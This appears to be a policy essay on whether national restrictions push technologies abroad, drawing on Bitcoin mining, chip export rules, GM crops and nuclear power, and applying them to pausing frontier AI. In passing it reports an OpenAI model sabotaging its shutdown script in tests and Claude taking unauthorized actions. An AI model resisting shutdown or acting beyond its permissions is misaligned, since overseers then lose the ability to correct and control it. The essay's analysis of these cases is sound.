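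Many Chinese miners evidently hid their activity. China's estimated computing power was zero in July and August 2021 but 30.47 exahashes per second in September, about a fifth of the world total (an exahash is a billion billion attempts at the puzzle). Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, just as the government was extending its ban. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reported that the Cambridge researchers suspected miners had used foreign proxies to hide their location until they felt safe. Underground miners relied on small, scattered sites and on electricity from outside the public grid, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*. The August figures therefore exaggerate both the Chinese exit and the growth in whichever countries hosted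 the proxies.

Even by January 2022, China's share was less than half its April 2021 level. As with the stem-cell papers, shares alone can't show how much of the lost activity moved abroad. However, world mining power fell in mid-2021 and then recovered, and miners elsewhere had a strong reason to fill the gap. The Bitcoin network issues new bitcoins at a nearly fixed rate regardless of how many machines are running, so each remaining machine earned more when Chinese machines went offline.

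Some of that expansion would have happened without the ban. Between September 2019 and April 2021, before the ban, China's estimated share had already fallen from about three-quarters, and the American share had roughly quadrupled. Calculating a precise displacement ratio would require separating this trend from the effect of the ban and knowing how many miners never left. But the ban very likely moved a large amount of mining abroad within months, which makes it the clearest case of rapid displacement since the 1970s. Bitcoin mining is an extreme case, since every machine does the same job and anyone in the world can earn the reward.

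### Chinese laboratories and foreign data centres

AI developers need large amounts of processing power, or compute, to train and run their models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could still legally rent these chips in other countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). A researcher in Beijing can train a model remotely on chips in Malaysia, so AI training, unlike Bitcoin mining, can move abroad without anyone shipping machines.

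American officials began reviewing the practice in August 2026, after the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips to rent in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). Other Chinese companies were also trying to secure foreign capacity because they expected tighter rules (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

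Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the tighter rule, which took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs an American licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers chips already abroad if their owner later transfers them or starts using them this way. The threshold for "significant" compute is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, and data centres that work together count as one. Centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the customer is American.

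Early reports suggest that Chinese laboratories had come to depend on foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing entirely, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI is already late with a new model, but the rule can't have caused the whole delay. One source attributed it partly to American companies' success in preventing distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). Moonshot's forecast is also weak evidence, because it comes from inside the company and was made only a week after the rule took effect.

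The chips will probably find other users. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers. The hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Part of the drop may only reflect the end of the rush to rent chips before the rule. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk.

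The American chip rules restrict a rival and leave American laboratories free to build whatever they like. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rules are meant to stop companies from using third countries to evade existing limits. Chinese companies went abroad because they could not buy enough advanced chips at home, while their own government wanted them to advance. Their behaviour shows how easily computing work crosses borders, but not whether foreign laboratories would do more if the United States paused its own development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

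### Chinese models in American companies

AI models can also cross borders as files. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and several Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. On 20 November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The committees' three examples were the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

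Airbnb uses versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. These models handle about 80,000 interactions a day on computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The import replacement share would not count any of this use, because no money or goods cross the border.

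The companies chose Chinese models on price and quality while American ones were freely available. No American restriction caused the switch, so it is not displacement. The committees chose the three examples as illustrations while arguing for tighter rules, and the examples do not show how common the practice is. They do show that a company can replace an American model with a foreign one without moving staff or equipment.

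The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but even that could be difficult to enforce. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that these versions are much harder to trace than foreign telecoms equipment. Future models are easier to withhold than those already released. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

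## What decides whether a restricted technology moves abroad

China's ban on Bitcoin mining moved more activity abroad, and faster, than any other restriction in the table below. Several others moved almost none, for very different reasons.

| Restriction | What fell at home | What grew abroad because of it | What filled the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliner, funding ended 1971 | Two prototypes and several thousand jobs | Almost nothing | Subsonic airliners | Strong |
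| German genetic engineering permits and law, 1980s to 1993 | Drug factories and some company research | Some company laboratories, mostly in the United States | Foreign drugs and older kinds of insulin | Good on the delays, weak on the amount that moved |
| EU limits on GM crops, since 1998 | Field trials and crops meant for Europe | Some trials and research jobs, very little farming | Conventional crops | Good on trials, weak on research |
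| American stem-cell funding limit, 2001–2009 | Research output for about three years | Little that anyone has measured | Private and state money | Moderate |
| German nuclear exit, 2011–2023 | All nuclear generation | Some coal and gas power, hardly any nuclear | Mostly German coal at first | Good for the early closures, weak for the last |
| Italian and Austrian votes against nuclear power | Existing and planned reactors | Probably little nuclear power | Mostly gas in Italy, coal at first in Austria | Weak |
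| Shale fracking bans in France, Germany and England | Possibly no gas at all | Possibly a little American shale gas | Imported gas | Weak |
| Singapore's pause on data centres, 2019–2022 | Perhaps 450 to 750 megawatts of growth | A substantial part of Johor's early growth | Projects with earlier permits | Moderate |
| China's Bitcoin mining ban, 2021 | Probably more than half of its share of world mining | Mining in the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere | Hidden mines in China | Good on direction, weak on the amount |
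| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | Some programming work, for a few days | Nothing that anyone has measured | VPNs and other AI tools | Mixed |

Because these restrictions differ in many ways, the most useful comparisons are between cases that share a technology, a country or a period and differ mainly in one respect.

### Funding limits and bans

Stem-cell research allows a fairly direct comparison, because the United States limited only federal money while countries such as Germany and Italry restricted the research itself. Vakili and colleagues counted papers from both groups. Relative to countries with flexible rules, Americans published 7% to 30% fewer papers on human embryonic stem cells than their output in other fields would predict, and countries with tight rules published about 70% fewer.

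A limit on government funding has a mild effect only if someone else is willing to pay. Harvard's donors and California's voters replaced some of the lost federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, but nobody offered to take over the funding of Boeing's supersonic airliner.

### What can move

Chinese Bitcoin miners could ship their computers to Kazakhstan or Texas and start earning again. The owners of German reactors could not move their plants, and reactors abroad generated hardly any more electricity after the German ones closed.

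Studies of pollution rules find a similar pattern. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2003) found that for most American industries the cost of controlling pollution was small and unrelated to trade. The industries with the highest costs were also the hardest to move. After accounting for this, the study found that higher costs increased imports in polluting industries that could relocate easily, an effect that an average across all industries would have hidden.

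Selling digital tokens to raise money for a new project takes hardly any local staff or equipment, so these sales should move abroad even more easily than mining machines. In July 2017 the American securities regulator concluded in a report that one project's tokens were securities, and its reasoning could apply to many others. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) counts token sales in eight regions of the world for each month from 2014 to 2021. After the regulator's report, Europe had about 14 more sales a month than expected from the trend in other regions.

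Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the report caused this shift, and their method could exaggerate it. Token sales boomed worldwide in 2017 and 2018. If sales had grown tenfold everywhere, a region that started with ten a month would have gained 90, while a region that started with one would have gained nine. Comparing the number of sales instead of growth rates would count this difference as a shift towards the larger market.

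Scientists can move too, but they may have nowhere equally good to go. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, the cluster typically doesn't move to another country. Its main example is nuclear power, where it suggests that strict American rules slowed reactor research worldwide. As evidence, it notes that countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970. The example is not very convincing, since reactors have also been slow and expensive to build in France under different rules.

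The general argument may still be right when the restricting country leads the field. German drug companies could move research to Boston and California in the 1980s because both were already ahead in biotechnology. If the leading country imposes the restriction, scientists who leave would have to join a weaker research centre abroad or build a new one.

### Customers, substitutes and profits

In response to German hostility towards genetic engineering, BASF opened a drug laboratory in Massachusetts but abandoned its GM potatoes. The decisions differed because BASF could sell the drugs in Germany, the United States and elsewhere, whereas it had designed the potatoes for European farmers and Europe was closed to them.

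Banning imports of a product can also push part of its supply chain abroad. China banned imports of some waste paper in 2017. *The Impact of a Raw Material Import Ban on Vertical Outward FDI* (2025) used a difference-in-differences comparison and found that affected Chinese firms became about 16% more likely to invest in other stages of their supply chain abroad. They presumably wanted to process the paper there and ship the processed material home.

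A domestic substitute reduces the need for imports. German coal and gas plants replaced most of the electricity lost in the country's first reactor closures. Britain has no domestic substitute for natural gas at a similar price, so imports would replace nearly all of any shale gas that its moratorium prevents it from producing. However, a domestic substitute can do more harm than the activity it replaces, as German coal did.

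These other factors matter little if the technology loses money. Foreign manufacturers were ready to replace both the American supersonic airliner and German genetically engineered insulin. The insulin makers had a growing business, but Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, went to only two airlines, both state-owned. Poland never banned fracking, but like the countries that did, it produced no commercial shale gas.

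### How long a restriction lasts

Italy blocked ChatGPT for only four weeks, and many programmers could wait or get around the block. West Germany's permit delays lasted for years and came just as chemical companies were choosing sites for new laboratories. The companies kept their American laboratories after the German rules improved.

Plant closures also make the effects of a restriction last. Curtis and colleagues found that losses of jobs and sales under the American Clean Air Act persisted, partly because some plants closed. A company can restore production at a working plant much faster than it can build a new one.

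How long companies expect a restriction to last may matter more than how long it actually lasts. BASF chose to build in America two years before Germany passed its genetic engineering law. If companies doubt a government's promise that a pause will be short, they may move abroad just as they would if it were permanent.

### Markets that foreign producers need

A country with strict rules can lose producers but usually keeps its consumers. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, used this difference to explain what she calls the Brussels effect, in which companies around the world follow EU rules even though no treaty requires them to.

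Bradford says the market must be large, and its government must be willing to make strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave, such as sales to consumers. A tax on financial trades doesn't meet this condition, because traders could do business elsewhere. Following the strictest rule everywhere must also be cheaper for companies than making separate versions. Dow, an American chemical company, announced that all its production would meet European rules, including products it sold elsewhere.

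GM crops meet these conditions only in part. Bradford points out that keeping GM and conventional harvests apart is expensive, because farmers and traders need separate fields, equipment and storage. Some American farmers therefore plant only the GM varieties that the EU has approved. European rules influenced which GM varieties these farmers chose but had little effect on how much GM crop they planted.

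European rules on GM crops had a much stronger effect on wheat than on maize, because American wheat growers feared losing their European and Japanese buyers, while maize growers had plenty of other customers. The rules helped stop GM wheat abroad, while farmers there kept planting more of other GM crops.

Similarly, EU car recycling rules had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean companies with many European customers adapted to them. Companies can also follow local rules only where they apply if separate versions are cheap to make. Film distributors, for instance, sell DVDs coded for different regions.

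Software is often easy to divide by region. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, notes that some American technology companies responded to EU rules by changing only their European services. It also says that nearly half of the companies citing the EU's AI law in their disclosures are based outside the EU, but a company can cite a law without applying it worldwide.

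Political pressure can weaken the rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* describes a European Commission proposal, made partly because of pressure from Washington, to pause implementation of the EU's AI law. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* is more optimistic about European influence because the EU remains the world's largest importer of digital services.

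Governments can also spread their rules by treaty. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that the EU is likely to seek international agreements where market pressure fails to reach important export markets. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from ITIF, an American think tank critical of EU regulation, gives the example of the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which restricted trade in GM organisms. The EU played a leading part in that agreement. Some African governments that adopted European-style rules may therefore have been responding more to a treaty or the wishes of aid donors than to the European market.

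### Researchers who leave and scandals that spread

In their study of gene editing, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt propose that a breakthrough makes it harder for a country to regulate a technology on its own. The breakthrough raises the rewards of working in the field, so scientists and companies that can move have more reason to go where the rules are looser. But it also makes people anxious, and a scandal in one country can turn people in another against the technology.

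A country with loose rules can gain researchers and investment while other countries share the damage from any scandal, so governments may keep their rules looser than they would otherwise like. If a scandal then leads many countries to tighten their rules at once, research that had moved abroad could shrink there too.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt counted researchers' moves between each pair of countries using about 120,000 genetics papers from 2002 to 2021. They also combined three earlier surveys into a scale of how strict 39 countries' rules were, from −2.1 to 3.3. After CRISPR appeared in 2012, each additional point of strictness in the destination, relative to the country of origin, was associated with about 0.03 fewer moves a year. That is tiny for any one pair of countries, but they added up such effects over eight years to estimate that Germany lost about 31 researchers.

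The comparison group, researchers who studied mental health and eating disorders, showed no significant shift. But the margin of error was wide enough to include a shift as large as the one among geneticists, so the comparison is only modestly reassuring. The study also found no significant increase in work with foreign partners, which geneticists in strict countries could have used to avoid the rules.

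The evidence on public opinion comes mainly from the survey experiment with invented news stories. Among Americans who read about a scandal, support for public funding of gene-editing research fell by about 0.6 points on a 0-to-10 scale if the scandal was American or British, and by 0.9 if it was Chinese. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. People answered right after reading, so these shifts may not have lasted.

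In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. English-language Twitter posts about CRISPR then became more negative in every country with enough posts to analyse. China had too few to be included.

In 2005, reports emerged that Hwang Woo-suk, South Korea's most famous cloning researcher, had faked results and pressed women in his laboratory to donate eggs. The government tightened its rules in response, and some Korean scientists later did embryo research in the United States, in one case with eggs from American donors. They might have sought American partners even without the stricter rules.

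Nuclear power provides better evidence that events abroad can change a country's laws. Italians voted against nuclear power a year after Chernobyl, and Germany closed eight reactors after Fukushima. But neither accident happened because nuclear engineers had moved to a country with looser rules.

That link between moving and scandals is the weakest part of the theory, and O'Brien-Udry and Pratt describe it as speculation. They found that countries with looser rules had more retracted gene-editing papers, but those countries include the United States and China, which publish a great deal. When O'Brien-Udry and Pratt looked at the share of papers retracted instead of the number, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant.

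### Factors that occur together

The comparisons of funding limits with bans and of wheat with maize are among the most informative, because each holds much else constant. The effects of mobility and profitability are harder to separate. Bitcoin mining is easy to move, needs no subsidy and earns the same reward anywhere in the world, whereas a nuclear reactor cannot be moved, takes years to build and usually depends on government support.

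Hoechst's insulin plant is a partial exception. The company expected it to be profitable but let it stand idle for years without rebuilding it abroad, which suggests that production tied to a fixed plant may not move even when the product sells well. But Bayer, another German company in the same industry, set up production in California during similar delays.

Governments rarely ban a popular technology, so it's hard to know how much of a decline in activity comes from the law and how much from reluctant customers, investors and scientists. The effect of a restriction's length is also uncertain, because the shortest one, Italy's block on ChatGPT, was among the easiest to evade.

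No country in the table banned outright a field of research that it led. The United States led embryonic stem-cell research but limited only federal funding for it. China had the most Bitcoin mining, but mining is a routine use of standard machines, not research. The cases therefore can't show how much research would leave a leading country after a ban, or whether it would continue at the same pace elsewhere.

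### How the choice of cases misleads

People tend to remember restrictions that did visible harm, and the companies harmed have reason to publicise it. Restrictions that changed little give journalists and researchers less to write about. The press widely reported BASF's move to North Carolina as a departure from Europe, although a good part of the company's crop research stayed there.

Technologies that disappeared everywhere are also easy to overlook because they left no foreign industry behind. Omitting them makes displacement look more common than it is. AI Impacts lists several that countries proposed but never developed, including Project Orion, a plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. It also describes how regulation has nearly eliminated vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

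A list of abandoned technologies has the opposite bias, because it leaves out those that continued. Some of the abandoned ones may have been too expensive or impractical to succeed under any rules, as the supersonic airliner probably was. Counting them all as successful restrictions would exaggerate what governments can achieve alone.

Countries also tend to restrict the technologies they value least. Austria could give up its reactor more easily because it had plenty of hydropower. France banned fracking while its nuclear plants supplied most of its electricity. The only GM maize available to European farmers controls a pest that is serious in just some regions. When a country loses little from a restriction, few people have much reason to continue the activity abroad. A country that restricted a technology its companies prized might see far more of the activity move abroad.

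The same problem affects statistical studies. *Three New Empirical Tests of the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Millimet and Roy, 2011) points out that most research on whether industry moves to avoid environmental rules ignores unmeasured differences between places. A state that cares little about attracting factories may regulate them strictly and also have poor roads or few skilled workers. A study that missed those differences would attribute all the lost investment to the rules.

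Ederington and colleagues found that the most heavily burdened industries are the least mobile, which could have a similar cause. Governments may regulate companies that can leave more lightly, or heavy industry may be both polluting and hard to move. In either case, the small effects of past rules on steelworks or power stations don't reliably predict how an industry that can move within months would respond.

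## The argument about slowing AI in one country

No country in the earlier cases banned a field of research that it led. An American pause in frontier AI would do that, and critics say it would hand the lead to China without delaying the technology. Most people who want slower development accept part of this objection, so they ask for an agreement with China instead of a pause by the United States alone.

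### The argument and who makes it

The argument has four steps:

1. A country slows or stops its development of frontier AI.
2. Its rivals continue.
3. Researchers, investors and customers move to wherever companies are still building the best models.
4. The world gets much the same AI at much the same time, but other companies and another government control it.

A pause in one country displaces AI development only if it makes rivals go faster, for instance because people and money move to them. The leading country can lose its lead even if rivals continue as before, but in that case the pause has not displaced anything.

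On 8 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, summarized the argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes him and disagrees with him in its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Trump administration had treated AI as a race since at least 2025, when it called its national AI plan *Winning the Race*.

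Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, extend the argument to treaties. They expect China to cheat on any agreement and the United States to obey it, because American courts would enforce it, so a pause signed by both countries would bind only the United States. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms-control agreements. They also think inspectors could hardly check compliance, since the same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They recommend developing AI as quickly as possible and denying China the means to keep up.

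The history of arms control is less bleak than Dodge and Hochberg's examples suggest. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Dodge and Hochberg also describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. If developers might lose control of advanced AI, building it as fast as possible is a poor way to stay safe. Much of the dispute is about whether a rival government with better AI is more dangerous than AI that nobody controls.

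Some of the companies building frontier AI accept a version of the argument. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. A pause by one laboratory would change which company leads without creating the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

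That statement is about one company, whereas a national law could stop every American laboratory at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also discussed countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first, but he still wants development to slow down.

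The argument may already have changed company policy. According to the website Live in the Future, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a binding promise to stop if its models outpaced its safety measures and adopted non-binding goals instead. The company reportedly reasoned that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors.

### Technologies that countries gave up

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on regulation that crushes centres of innovation, thinks people underestimate how long a technology can go without progress. No American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023, and the economy kept growing without them. He also argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because other countries can copy a design once it exists, which favours stopping before anyone has built the dangerous version.

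His argument is strongest when one country is far ahead. If Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones, there is already a second centre of innovation that American rules can't shut down. Most of his evidence comes from worldwide pauses that lasted about 50 years. These show that societies can do without a technology, but they don't show that one country can stop it for everyone.

Rival states have sometimes refrained from developing weapons. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

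These cases are some evidence against the assumption that states always build whatever might give them an advantage. But it is often hard to tell whether a government stopped because a weapon was dangerous or because it was expensive and not very useful. Weapons like these also took years of spending before they were useful, and they had no private customers. AI companies can sell each new model as they go, so they have much more reason to continue.

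### A pause by agreement

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that critics attack a proposal hardly anyone has made, which is for America to pause alone. One character repeatedly suggests negotiating with China, and the other keeps answering that America can't pause alone. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China also signs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, who says the goal is not for one's own country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

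Support for developing tools to slow AI has spread within the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to help develop them (Fortune, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. As a leading company, Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown that preserved its position, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

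The Center for American Progress wanted the United States and China to start cooperating on AI at talks planned for September 2026. It proposed an emergency line for AI incidents and a narrow shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase Chinese state television had used. It also asked both sides to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It argued that Beijing has selfish reasons to cooperate, since an uncontrolled system could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Amodei wrote in November that the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. These steps are useful but fall far short of an agreement to slow AI development.

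Verification is the hardest part of any agreement. Anthropic thinks it is possible in principle, but concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that a developer who cheated while others stopped could take the lead. Dodge and Hochberg are right that a treaty nobody can check might become a unilateral pause, but they treat the problem as permanent when hardly anyone has tried to solve it.

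### Lawsuits and voluntary delays

Some Americans have asked for something close to a unilateral halt. On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want the court to bar the companies from further developing products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI.

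As Claims Journal describes it, the order the plaintiffs want would not depend on what China does. The suit is therefore an exception to Alexander's claim that almost nobody wants to stop alone, although the plaintiffs may mainly hope to force the companies or Congress to negotiate. An order against five American companies would not stop foreign laboratories or new American ones.

Plaintiffs in other cases have asked for less. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request is still pending. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the systems share human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

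Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily. It paused some of its training while it improved its monitoring (Axios (2026), *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). In November, it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

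According to the displacement argument, investors will desert a company that slows down. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay. This is only mild evidence against the prediction, because the delay was short and investors may have seen it as a sign of good management. A pause with no end date could have frightened them.

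A company can announce a delay on its own, but Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. A national law could remove that obstacle. It would also remove each company's fear of its American competitors, which may be as strong as its fear of Chinese ones. In 2023 an open letter called for every laboratory to pause for six months, and none did. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, this was because no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

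### A simple model of a pause

In a hypothetical case, two countries are developing AI at the same pace, and the leader is L months ahead. The leader then stops for P months, while its rival advances at r times its earlier pace. If r is 1, the pause does not change the rival's pace. If r is below 1, the rival has slowed down, and if r is above 1, it has sped up.

At the end of the pause, the leader is where it was, L months ahead of the rival's old position. The rival has made rP months of progress. Without the pause, the leader would have reached L + P. The delay to the world's best AI is the gap between that point and whichever country is now in front:

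delay = L + P − (the larger of L and rP)

This is the same as the smaller of P and L + (1 − r)P. For a twelve-month pause, it gives these results:

| Rival's pace (r) | Leader 6 months ahead | Leader 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12-month delay; the two are level | 12-month delay; leader still 6 months ahead |
| 1 | 6-month delay; rival 6 months ahead | 12-month delay; the two are level |
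| 1.5 | No delay; rival 12 months ahead | 6-month delay; rival 6 months ahead |

If the leader starts six months ahead and r is 1, it falls behind even though nothing has moved abroad and the displacement ratio is zero. AI progress worldwide is still delayed by six months. If r is 1.5, the leader gives up twelve months of progress and the rival makes six months more than it otherwise would have. That displacement ratio of only 50% is enough to cancel the whole delay.

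Whether a leader stays ahead depends as much on the length of its pause as on the rival's reaction. It stays ahead if it pauses for less than L ÷ r months, where L is its lead in months and r is the rival's speed during the pause divided by the rival's earlier speed. With a six-month lead, it could pause for almost six months if the rival kept its old pace, or almost four if the rival sped up by 50%. Bessent's claim that America can't pause because China won't is therefore too strong. America would lose its lead if it paused for long, but it could use part of that lead to make its systems safer.

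How long the United States could stop without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. This is one chief executive's estimate, and he was using it to show how much a six-week delay matters. He adds that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single company has less time to spare than the country as a whole.

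The model includes only one rival and assumes that a month of progress is always worth the same. If AI increasingly builds its own successors, later months could be worth far more than earlier ones, and a small lead could grow quickly. The leader's researchers might also keep finding better methods during a pause and catch up when it ends, so some of the delay would be temporary. The model also leaves out how careful each country is. A six-month delay could do more harm than good if a more reckless developer ends up in front.

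The value of a delay depends on how developers use it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because that year's models were too simple to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He believes that spending an extra year or two studying and correcting today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

### How fast rivals would go

The value of r differed across the earlier cases. Foreign reactors ran about as much after Germany closed its own as they would have otherwise, which corresponds to an r of about 1. Bitcoin mining abroad sped up sharply after China's ban. The makers of supersonic airliners watched one another closely enough that American officials felt able to slow down when a British project ended. A Chinese government that is spending heavily to catch up with the United States might also feel less urgency if the Americans stopped, or it might see an opportunity and spend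 more.

Chinese developers would also lose something if American progress stopped, because they learn from American models. White House officials publicly accused them of distilling American models after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Dodge and Hochberg consider it almost certain that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on Western models' outputs, but they cite no evidence. They also note that Claude wrote most of that part of their paper.

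Copying helps a follower catch up but is much less useful for overtaking. Suppose the rival in the example keeps its pace for six months, until it catches up, and then moves half as fast because it has nothing better left to copy. A twelve-month pause would then delay the world's best AI by nine months instead of six, and the rival would end up three months ahead instead of six. If Chinese laboratories now depend mostly on their own research, they would slow down less after catching up.

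Access to advanced chips may matter more than copying. Dodge and Hochberg note that the United States and its allies control most of these chips and the tools for making them, and cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years. They want to use the advantage to keep China behind. The same controls would also make an American pause less risky, because a rival short of chips could not fully exploit the pause. Their evidence against a treaty is therefore also partly evidence that a pause could work.

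The controls have gaps, however. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. The November 2026 rule on rented chips closes some of these gaps, and Moonshot's forecast of slower releases suggests the rule could have a real effect. But a long pause would leave American chip makers with fewer customers at home and strong reason to lobby for more exports.

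Researchers who move abroad could also raise r. Those leaving the leading country would have nowhere equally good to go, and strict rules drove few geneticists out of Germany. But AI researchers can work remotely, and a pause might leave thousands of them with little to do. Many would probably prefer Britain, Canada or another friendly country to China, so the American government could reduce the risk by persuading its allies to pause too.

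The United States could apply a pause on AI to American companies and citizens abroad. AI Impacts notes that the country takes an expansive view of where its laws apply, and that it tried the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in New York after he had moved his business to the Bahamas. This would make it harder for an American company to avoid a pause by renting a data centre overseas, but it would do little to stop a foreign company from hiring the American company's foreign staff.

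### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

The most obvious difference is AI's military value. Governments let supersonic airliners and GM wheat fail when customers didn't want them, but they may pay for AI even if it makes no profit. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to target about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work, and that about four of the intrusions succeeded. Governments that expect such attacks have a reason to want better AI for defence, while any government planning them has a reason to keep developing AI even if another country pauses.

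AI also changes much faster. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead of another can handle tasks nearly three times as long. BASF took two years from deciding to build a laboratory in the United States to starting construction, so a pause in AI could be over before a company had built anything abroad. But a few months would be enough for an existing rival to catch up.

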